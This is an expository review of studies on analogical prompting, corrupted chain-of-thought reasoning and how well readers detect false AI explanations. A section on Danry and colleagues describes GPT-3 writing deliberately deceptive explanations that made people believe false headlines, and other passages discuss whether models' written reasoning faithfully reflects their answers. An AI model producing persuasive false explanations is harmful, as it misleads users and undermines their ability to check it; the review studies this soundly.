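The choice of analogies may explain these results. He and colleagues chose one at random from those that expressed the right strength of evidence. The beak could therefore stand for any definite sign, and it added no information to a sentence that already contained the word "definitely". An analogy that explained why irregular streaks suggest cancer, perhaps by comparing them with something spreading beyond its borders, might do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

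### How analogies fail

An analogy fails when the relations on its two sides don't match. One crowd worker wrote that lemon is seldom found in high-calorie food, and that this is similar to how having hair is irrelevant for recognising a human. But "seldom found" means that lemon is evidence against a dish being high in calories, whereas "irrelevant" means that hair isn't evidence either way. Three of the five experts who rated this analogy gave the similarity of its relations 1 out of 5, but another gave it 5.

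The same thing can happen when a model works from a recalled problem. Suppose each pilot instead chose fish or steak by tossing a coin. The choices would be independent, so the right answer would be $\frac12\times\frac12=\frac14$. A model that copied the method from the ball problems would still reduce the number of fish meals after the first choice and answer $\frac15$. In Yasunaga and colleagues' sample of 50 wrong answers, 8 came from relying too heavily on particular examples. Another 12 came from a gap between the examples and the new problem, such as the new problem being harder.

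An analogy also fails if the reader doesn't know the subject it draws on. To explain why a fireplace isn't enough to identify a bedroom, one crowd worker pointed out that wigs appear in both pantomimes and courtrooms. This works for readers who know that British barristers wear wigs, and probably confuses others. Another worker's analogy, about the difficulty of finding bargains in Harrods, an expensive London department store, received the lowest score for familiarity. A model has a similar problem when it recalls an example it can't solve, as GPT-3.5 did with 38% of its related MATH problems.

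Both faults are hard to screen out in advance. The experts gave the analogies high average scores for familiarity (4.19 out of 5) and simplicity (4.11), but lower ones for how well the relations (3.01) and individual concepts (2.66) matched. Their agreement about which analogies were helpful was barely better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14). He and colleagues conclude that analogy-based explanations need to suit the individual reader.

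### Where the imagined headlines fit

Sharma and colleagues' cross-domain prompt resembles both uses of a related domain but isn't a good example of either.

| Technique | What comes from the related domain | What should carry over | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical prompting | Similar problems with solutions | A method | The model |
| Analogy for a reader | A familiar case | A relation | The reader |
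| Cross-domain headline prompt | Five imagined headlines | The author's style | The model, although readers see them too |

In analogical prompting, the model recalls problems whose solutions it can adapt. An imagined headline about art offers no such solution, because it has no article behind it and nobody knows whether the author would have written it. It also doesn't explain the real headline, since the prompt doesn't instruct the model to match the parts of one to the parts of the other. Sharma and colleagues give the example of guessing what someone who writes headlines about politics might write about economics. Only the author's voice stays the same between the two, so the prompt mostly tests style transfer.

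The headline task isn't a strong test of style transfer either. The model either has to infer the author's style from one or two sentences of an article or is given five of the author's earlier headlines. In the second case, the five samples it invents can only repeat or distort what the real ones contain. This may be why cross-domain explanations showed no clear advantage over pre-hoc ones in headline quality or in the trust rankings.

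The prompt was partly meant to find out whether readers would consider such reasoning well founded or extraneous. Some participants commented that hypothesised headlines and metaphors made responses less trustworthy. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many people mentioned either, and a metaphor could have appeared in any style of response. Participants who complained about the headlines may have objected to seeing the model's rough work. Headlines that only help the model to write could stay hidden, whereas an analogy meant for the reader has to be shown.

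A version of Qin and colleagues' control would show whether the other domains matter. The model would write five headlines in other fields under one prompt, five in the article's own field under another, and five unrelated sentences of similar length under a third. Readers would see only the final headline. If all three prompts produced equally good headlines, changing the domain would have contributed nothing.

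## Do models answer worse when the reasoning is false?

False reasoning does the most harm when a model uses it to work out its answer. When researchers inserted a mistake into reasoning that a model was still writing, its answer changed about half the time on algebra problems but only 7% of the time on easy science questions. False reasoning in worked examples or training data has often done less harm. In one experiment with mazes, models trained on reasoning that belonged to a different maze did better than models trained on correct reasoning.

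### What the controls separate

A true explanation makes the text longer, repeats relevant facts, shows the model a format and gives it valid steps. If accuracy rises, any of these could be the reason. To separate them, researchers compare true explanations with *empty text*, such as a row of dots, which adds length but no information, and with *false text*, which looks like a real explanation but contains untrue statements or invalid steps. The table uses invented accuracies to show what each comparison isolates.

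| Explanation | Accuracy (%) | Change from the row above (points) | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | | |
| Empty | 52 | +2 | Extra text and the computation that comes with it |
| False | 61 | +9 | Relevant words and format, minus any harm from the errors |
| True | 70 | +9 | Truth |

True explanations raise accuracy by 20 points here and false ones raise it by 11, so false explanations keep 55% of the gain. Dividing the two accuracies (61/70) gives a higher figure, 87%, because it includes the 50% that the model scores without any explanation. The change from empty to false text can also be the net result of two opposite effects, such as relevant facts adding 15 points and errors subtracting 6.

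These comparisons work only if four other things stay the same:

- **The answer.** If a false example also ends in a wrong answer, that answer may be what misleads the model.
- **Length.** A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers.
- **Fluency.** A model may do badly with scrambled words simply because it has rarely seen such text.
- **Position.** An explanation can change the answer only if it comes first, which is why GPT-3.5's drop on paper titles in the headline study isn't clear evidence that false reasoning lowers accuracy.

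The experiments below mostly use two of the four kinds of falsity described earlier, wrong facts and invalid steps, because researchers can check those without knowing how a model reached its answer.

### False reasoning in worked examples

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in the worked examples that come before a new question. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid version adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6 without explanation to also get 39.

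Other versions put the parts of the reasoning in the wrong order or replaced it with reasoning about something else, such as a woman growing her hair to donate it. The table shows accuracy on 800 math word problems from GSM8K.

| Reasoning in the examples | text-davinci-002 (%) | text-davinci-003 (%) | PaLM (%) | Flan-PaLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
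| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| About something else | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that invalid reasoning achieves over 80–90% of the performance of valid reasoning. For text-davinci-002, the ratio of the two accuracies is 81%, but the share of the gain is smaller:

$$\frac{39.5-15.4}{48.5-15.4}\approx0.73$$

Validity therefore made a difference for this model. The valid prompt alone led to the right answer on 134 questions, and the invalid prompt alone did so on 62. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. Part of the gap may come from a wrong answer in the invalid prompt rather than from its reasoning, though, because one of its eight examples ends with 37 golf balls instead of 33.

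When text-davinci-002 answered correctly after invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always sound, so it had copied the step-by-step format but not the errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to reason in training and that the examples mainly showed them what kind of text to write. Flan-PaLM fits this account, because it had already trained on step-by-step solutions to this kind of problem and none of the corruptions affected it much.

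Irrelevant reasoning did far more harm. Text-davinci-002 scored lower with it than with no reasoning, and in 15 of the 20 replies that the team read, the model's own reasoning was irrelevant too. Qin and colleagues found that unrelated examples don't hurt on mathematics, but their examples were complete problems with their own solutions, whereas here each question came with a solution to some other question. A model that follows these mismatched examples learns to ignore the question. The examples' answers also changed to match the irrelevant reasoning. In one, Leah and her sister had 21 chocolates left instead of 39. Those wrong answers may have added to the harm.

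Critics objected that such studies used too few tasks and that the tasks were easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) by testing Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which had been especially difficult for earlier models. They gave Codex three worked examples per task, all with correct answers. The reasoning in one invalid example treats "not not True" as "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, then makes a second error that cancels out the first.

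On average, the model scored highest when the examples contained valid reasoning, slightly lower when the reasoning was invalid, and lowest when there was none. The ranking varied by task. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote only one version of each invalid example, so different errors might have done more or less harm. They also lacked the resources to test more than one model.

While preparing the prompts, they found that the earlier study's "true" examples already contained mistakes for at least three tasks. In one example, an earlier step produced −41, but the writer miscopied it as −61 and then multiplied it by −3 to get 123. That was the right answer to the problem, since −41 × −3 is 123, but the step as written should have given 183.

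Newer reasoning models can be misled by an example even when it is correct. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when an example shares many words with the new question, a reasoning model often treats the two as equivalent and copies intermediate steps, or even the conclusion.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps in training data

False reasoning in training data changes the model itself, while a false example in a prompt affects only one conversation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. They used 4,618 traces with correct answers and corrupted these for most of the comparisons. For the wrong-answer condition, they used the same number of traces with wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

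| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

(The paper's results table gives 56.7 as the average without extra training, but the four scores beside it average 54.2.)

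Traces that reach wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Even that figure is uncertain, because most of the drop comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved three fewer of the 30 problems. These traces may also contain many correct steps, so their reasoning may be less false than their answers suggest.

Random digits look like a more severe test. Yet at 70% corruption, the right digit is still much the most common one in any given place. If each digit has a 70% chance of replacement by a random digit from 0 to 9, the original appears with probability

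$$0.3+0.7\times0.1=0.37$$

while each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07. A model that learns these frequencies and picks the most probable digit can still calculate correctly. When random digits replace all the originals, every digit has probability 0.1 and the training text contains nothing to learn about arithmetic. This may be why accuracy falls from 62.0% to 2.7% instead of declining steadily. If the corruption also reached the final answers, the model may simply have learned to answer at random.

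Li's team found that shuffling the steps does more harm than putting errors in them. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Training with steps from other problems lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model, even though each step was coherent and came from a correct trace.

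### Reasoning from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) got a different result with irrelevant reasoning. They trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained the maze, a trace of the search for a path, and a correct path.

The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly examines the square with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The trace lists each square as the algorithm finds and examines it, so a program can check every operation. In the *swapped* condition, each maze kept its correct path but had another maze's trace. The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. The test mazes were of the same type as the training mazes.

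| Mazes | Solutions only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Caves with loops | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Without loops, after reinforcement learning | – | 89.6 | 99.5 |
| Caves with loops, after reinforcement learning | – | 89.1 | 98.5 |

The first lead for swapped traces is only about twice its standard error, but the 33-point lead in caves is much too large to be sampling error. When these models produced a correct path, the trace they wrote before it was never valid for the maze. The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, and describes the results as largely consistent.

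In the swapped condition, the models train on the same traces in a different order, so the answers and the average trace length stay the same. The experiment has no empty-text control, in which a model would be trained to write the same number of meaningless tokens. That control would show how much of the rise from 10.0% comes from extra computation and how much from generic knowledge that the swapped traces still contain, such as which squares are next to each other.

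Even models trained on correct traces sometimes gave correct answers after incorrect traces. In caves, 18.9% of the correct paths followed a trace with at least one invalid operation. This check is strict, since one error in thousands of tokens fails the whole trace. But after reinforcement learning, the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, while the model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%.

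### Scrambled reasons before and after the answer

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) varied where the reasons appeared and whether they were coherent. They had a teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write reasons for the correct answers to commonsense questions. They then trained three smaller models on the answers and reasons, with the reasons either before or after the answer. For the scrambled versions, they shuffled the words within each set of reasons. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

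| Training text | GPT-2 (%) | Phi-1.5 (%) | Gemma-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasons, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Scrambled reasons, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then reasons | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Answer, then scrambled reasons | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Scrambling the reasons hardly affected accuracy when they came after the answer. As with Do and colleagues' essay grader, those reasons could help only during training, and their vocabulary seems to have been enough to provide that help. A few of the most influential words worked about as well as the full reasons, with GPT-2 scoring 71.3%. When the reasons came first, the models had to write scrambled text before every answer, and their accuracy fell to between 19% and 35%.

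Scrambled text differs from false text because it keeps the informative words but destroys the grammar, so the collapse could come from lost meaning or lost fluency. Some of it could also come from models never reaching an answer. When blanks replaced a large share of the words, models often kept writing blanks until they ran out of space, and something similar may have happened with scrambled text.

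Wadhwa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with a fixed number of meaningless placeholder tokens before each answer. Accuracy improved with up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually declined. It never matched that of the model trained on real reasons, so extra computation can account for only part of the benefit of real reasons.

### Mistakes in the model's own reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) put a specific false step into reasoning that a model was using to answer a question, which none of the experiments above did. An assistant model with 175 billion parameters first reasoned step by step about multiple-choice questions. A second model then rewrote one sentence of that reasoning to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there and gave a final answer.

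In one question, 30% of the inhabitants of an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The assistant originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over different positions for the mistake, together with the assistant's normal accuracy.

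| Task | Answers changed by a mistake (%) | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 11 | 88 | 90 |
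| ARC Easy (school science) | 7 | 96 | 96 |

Mistakes in the reasoning changed answers most often on tasks where the assistant did badly without reasoning. On ARC Easy, it answered 96% of questions correctly without reasoning, so it could ignore a false step or recover from one. On HellaSwag, mistakes changed nearly a quarter of the answers, but the assistant was more accurate when it didn't reason at all, so sensitivity to mistakes doesn't show that reasoning helps.

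The first column counts changed answers, not lost accuracy. More than half of the original AQuA answers were wrong, and a mistake in the reasoning could change one of those to another wrong answer or even the right one. Some answers may also have changed because the assistant rewrote the rest of its reasoning with some randomness. When Lanham and colleagues reworded the start of the reasoning without changing its meaning and let the assistant continue, accuracy stayed almost the same. But they measured accuracy in that test and changed answers in the other, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of falsity.

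As a control, the team replaced all the reasoning with dots. Accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some. Real reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA by 15 points, so extra computation alone can't explain that gain. GPT-2 benefited from placeholder tokens in the 2024 experiment, but it had trained with them, whereas the assistant probably hadn't seen answers that follow long rows of dots. Empty text may help only after a model has learned to use it.

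*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same test to a method that splits a question into smaller ones and answers each separately. Inserted mistakes changed the final answer more often with this method than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The method is therefore less robust to errors, but its answers depend more on the visible reasoning.

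These results come from 2023 and may not hold for current reasoning models, whose traces often include checks and second attempts that may correct an inserted mistake. Larger models may also rely less on written reasoning for a given task. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. To test a reasoning model, a researcher could replace one sentence of its trace with a false one, a reworded true one or a row of dots, then measure accuracy and how often the answer changes. Making the model answer immediately in half the cases would show whether later checks undo the effect of the replacement.

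### Why false reasoning has such different effects

The results differ partly because some experiments put the false text in worked examples and others put it in the model's own reasoning. An error in a worked example affects the answer only if the model imitates it. The chocolate example still shows the model how to take numbers from the question, calculate in steps and finish with an answer, and the model can do all that correctly for a new question. An error in the model's own reasoning affects the answer much more directly. Once the model has written that 20% of television owners have four sets, its next calculation will use 20% unless it goes back to the question.

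False training data changes the probabilities themselves. With fully swapped traces, the trace $e$ gives no information about the correct path $y$ through the maze $q$, so the best prediction is

$$p(y\mid q,e)=p(y\mid q)$$

The model can learn to ignore the trace's content and find the path from the maze itself. Swapping only some of the traces makes this harder, because the trace is then sometimes useful and sometimes misleading. In a smaller version of the maze experiment, accuracy fell when a few of the traces came from other mazes and rose again as that share grew, eventually matching or exceeding the accuracy with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent but not necessarily correct.

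This may also explain why irrelevant steps hurt Qwen but irrelevant traces didn't hurt the maze models. Qwen had already learned to base its answers on its own reasoning before this training began. A few thousand disjointed traces may have taught it to write disjointed reasoning without teaching it to stop using that reasoning. The maze models hadn't already learned to rely on their reasoning, and they trained on 500,000 examples. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also differ in task, model size and how they mixed the traces.

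### Does this mean that content doesn't matter?

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact, but their own results are the best evidence against this. Replacing every digit with a random one reduced accuracy to 2.7%, even though every sentence stayed in place and in order. The milder corruptions left most of the useful content intact, so they don't show what would happen without it. The distinction between content and structure also doesn't hold up well, because a step taken from another problem both breaks the sequence and has the wrong content.

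In the maze experiment, the models did well even though the swapped traces contained nothing specific to the maze. This shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace whose statements are false. It doesn't show that content never matters, because these models were trained from the start on traces that contained no information about the path. A model that calculates a percentage in one sentence and uses it in the next relies on what it wrote.

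A second reply comes from *State over Tokens* (2025), which argues that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that reading them as English can be misleading. If so, a sentence that is false to a reader might still hold information the model can use. This could be true of some models, but two of the 2023 results count against it as a general account. Rewording the assistant's reasoning barely changed its accuracy, so the useful information probably wasn't in the choice of words. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the assistant went on to calculate 6%, as a person reading the sentence would.

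## Do readers notice when an explanation is false or empty?

Readers often catch an explanation that contradicts itself or conflicts with something they can see, but they miss many that skip a step or state a wrong fact they can't check. When ChatGPT's explanation supported the wrong answer, people checking facts were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help. A false account of how the model reached its answer is even harder to catch, because the text may contain no sign that it is false.

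### Empty explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from psychology. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1978 finding by Langer and colleagues that people comply with a request more often when it comes with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. This is known as *mindlessness*, because people respond to the presence of a reason without evaluating it. Complying with a request isn't the same as believing an answer, though, so the result is better evidence about behaviour than about trust.

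Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to intelligent systems in 2019. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) report in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that justifications with no information could affect trust about as much as real explanations.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo control with explanations from language models, but no people took part. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote the explanations and served as the readers. A separate forecasting program predicted a household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. The readers saw the forecast, the data behind it and a score for how much each input had contributed. They then judged which of four sizes the forecast's error was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

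| Explanation shown with the data | Correct judgements (%) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 3.81 |
| Written for this week | 47.9 | 3.95 |
| Written for a different week | 45.8 | 3.90 |

Neither the real explanation nor the placebo significantly improved accuracy. The real explanation raised confidence (p = 0.002), and the placebo raised it slightly less (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, made the models more confident.

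The data are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. The difference in confidence between the two explanations wasn't significant (p = 0.12), but in the team's statistical model the placebo's effect was 62% as large as the real explanation's, so content may account for part of the rise in confidence. In another experiment on the same task, adding a real explanation to the same data did not significantly raise confidence (p = 0.62). Accuracy with a real explanation was 39.2% in that experiment and 47.9% in this one, a larger difference than any effect in the table, even though the condition appears to be the same.

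The placebo was closer to a false explanation than an empty one, because it explained a different week and so made specific claims about the wrong numbers. A reader could have found the mismatch by comparing the explanation with the data beside it. The models' confidence rose anyway, but nobody asked them whether the explanation fitted the week, so they may have detected the mismatch without it affecting their confidence.

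Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would sway people more than it sways models, and they call for studies with people. Such a study would need an explanation with nothing to check, such as "The answer is B because B is the option that best fits the question." Readers would see the same answer with that sentence, with a real explanation of the same length, or with no explanation. If the empty sentence and the real explanation raised trust equally, the presence of text would be enough to raise trust, whatever it said.

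### False reasons for a right answer

An explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 68 people, who each read six answers to factual questions. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer is that Miami is in Florida, not on the West Coast. The correct explanation places Miami on the Atlantic coast. The incorrect one places it first in California and then on the Atlantic coast, but reaches the same conclusion.

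The researchers also ended some explanations with a sentence expressing certainty or hesitation about the reasoning. Each person saw every combination of correctness and certainty, so the rows below show the same ratings grouped in two ways.

| Explanation | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Accepted the answer (%) | Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
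| Correct | 4.09 | 3.87 | 94 | 5.77 |
| Incorrect | 3.81 | 3.64 | 86 | 5.47 |
| With a sentence of certainty | 4.14 | 3.95 | 96 | 5.96 |
| With neither sentence | 3.97 | 3.76 | 91 | 5.59 |
| With a sentence of hesitation | 3.75 | 3.55 | 84 | 5.31 |

False reasons lowered trust in the information by 0.28 points. Readers must have noticed something, but the drop is small given that the text placed Miami in California. Whether the closing sentence sounded certain or hesitant made a larger difference, 0.39 points, although that sentence gave readers no evidence about the question.

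Acceptance doesn't measure detection well here, because someone who spots the mistake about California can still accept the answer if they know where Miami is. If the answers were right, as the Miami one is, the fall in acceptance from 94% to 86% means that false explanations led people to reject more right answers. Sun and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation was correct and consistent with the answer, which would have measured detection directly, but their results section doesn't include the replies.

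Their comments suggest that a mismatch between the explanation and the answer was especially damaging. One participant became more wary because "the final answer seemed more right, while reasoning said something else." Sun and colleagues also write that incorrect explanations reduced trust more than showing no explanation, but every response in their experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment could not test this.

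Different groups saw the explanation at once, after a short delay, or only when they pressed a button. Their average trust in the information was 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 respectively, with no significant difference between them. With about 23 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 points or more, twice the effect of making the reasons false, so timing could still have a modest effect.

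### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues asked readers whether they had spotted an error. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with reasoning that two annotators had checked for errors. They then removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

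Readers first answered "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and said whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

Some people report errors that aren't there, as 15.5% did with sound reasoning. If readers of flawed reasoning who miss the real error report one at the same rate, the share who noticed it is

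$$\frac{\text{share who reported an error}-0.155}{1-0.155}$$

The table's third column gives this estimate.

| Reasoning | Reported an error (%) | Estimated share who noticed it (%) | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 28 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 63 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 60 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

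Missing steps were by far the hardest to catch. Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing step, they have to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have noticed the gap but considered the missing step too obvious to need stating.

The participants also had an advantage over most users, because they were asked about errors and so knew what to look for. Someone who only wants the verdict might catch fewer errors.

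Readers who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave it an average trust rating of 1.99. Readers who reported none gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Unnoticed errors seem to reduce trust in the system only slightly. This comparison can't show that spotting the error lowered trust, because readers who disliked the verdict may have searched harder for errors or reported one to express their disagreement. Readers missed the error and expressed high agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, roughly twice the share for contradictions (14.5%) and invented details (13.0%).

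A confident tone made readers less likely to report errors. The researchers changed only the wording, using phrases such as "it is evident that" to sound confident and words such as "might" to sound hesitant. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers scrutinize reasoning less. They describe the percentages for each tone as averages over the three kinds of error, but that doesn't fit their other results. The rates for the three kinds of error average 58%, while the rates for the tones average 46%, close to the 48% average when we include sound reasoning. The tone figures therefore probably also count false alarms, where readers reported an error in sound reasoning. Confident wording may have made people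 less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

The same pattern appeared when six AI models looked for the errors. They caught 30% to 68% of missing steps but 70% to 94% of contradictions. Giving models a list of possible error types instead of a general question raised the share of missing steps they caught from 31% to 79%, while false alarms on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. With a prompt aimed at missing steps, they caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Nobody tested whether a similar list would help people.

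Missing steps may also be the most common of these faults. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 check ordinary reasoning from six models, it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts.

### Arguments for a false conclusion

A false explanation matters most when it supports a false answer. Danry and colleagues had people rate news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise the rating. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong, and GPT-3 wrote reasons to support them.

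The published paper reports 11,780 ratings from 589 people. The earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reported 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. The published methods section also lists 12,200 ratings of trivia statements, which would account for most of the difference.

In the published results, a wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines (a regression coefficient of 0.71 on the five-point scale) and lowered belief in true ones (−1.72). Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72, respectively. Readers therefore found wrong verdicts more convincing when they came with false explanations, and didn't treat the explanations as a warning sign.

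Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and conclude that they were more persuasive. This claim needs more caution, partly because the comparison wasn't preregistered. If someone gives a true headline a 4, an honest explanation can raise that by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. So if people already leaned towards the truth, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings, even if they were no better as arguments. The team instead suggests novelty and emotional content as possible reasons.

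The researchers called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict, and invalid otherwise. When the AI wrongly endorsed a false headline, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid (a coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.02), so some readers seem to have noticed that the reason didn't support the verdict. When the AI wrongly rejected a true headline, validity had no significant effect (p = 0.13).

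People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about the topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation (0.18, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause, but people rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so a persuasive one may have made them feel better informed.

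These explanations were also unusually good, because the team generated five per headline for each side, ranked them automatically and picked from the best. This selection suits a study of deliberate misinformation, but the results may overstate how persuasive a typical false explanation is.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, studied explanations that were wrong by accident. Eighty people, in five groups of 16 that each saw different help, checked 20 claims apiece. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, based its explanations on passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people in each group judged a claim correctly. For every group, the columns separate the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got right from those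 it got wrong.

| Shown with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right (%) | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw nothing. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Some said that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Si and colleagues call the drop from 49% to 35% significant, but it is only about 1.7 times its standard error. There is stronger evidence for the 21-point gap between the explanation and the two-sided arguments (p = 0.009).

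Whether explanations are better than passages depends on how often the model is right. If $q$ is the share of claims on which it is right, explanations lead to more correct judgements when

$$0.87q+0.35(1-q)>0.79q+0.54(1-q),\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>0.70$$

ChatGPT was only just above this threshold, which is why the two groups had almost the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%). Readers given explanations took about one minute per claim, compared with about two and a half for the other group. A more accurate model would raise the overall accuracy of readers given explanations, though the model's remaining errors could be just as hard to catch.

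### What makes an error visible?

These experiments suggest that detection depends on whether readers can check the claim, see a contradiction, and compare the claim with an alternative. No experiment varied all three together, so their relative importance is uncertain.

Readers probably caught so many invented details in the moral scenarios because they could check the reasoning against the picture and description on the screen. Readers of ChatGPT's explanations had no such source unless the researchers also gave them the Wikipedia passages. When people who saw both correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 63.5% of the reasons they gave relied on the passages.

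Giving readers a source isn't always enough for them to notice a false explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw only the passages were right 54% of the time, and those who also saw its explanation were right 43% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the passages cancelled out the explanation's influence. The passages were also long, with up to ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each, and they lacked some of the necessary evidence for nearly a fifth of the claims.

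Readers can spot a *visible contradiction* without an outside source. One claim stated, in roundabout language, that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave is in the Bronx. One reader remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Such contradictions accounted for 40.7% of the correct decisions people made despite a wrong explanation. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on answers with contradictory explanations.

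Contradictions can therefore help readers catch a careless explanation, but not a wrong one that is consistent. If a model's writing became more coherent without becoming equally accurate, readers would have fewer contradictions to notice.

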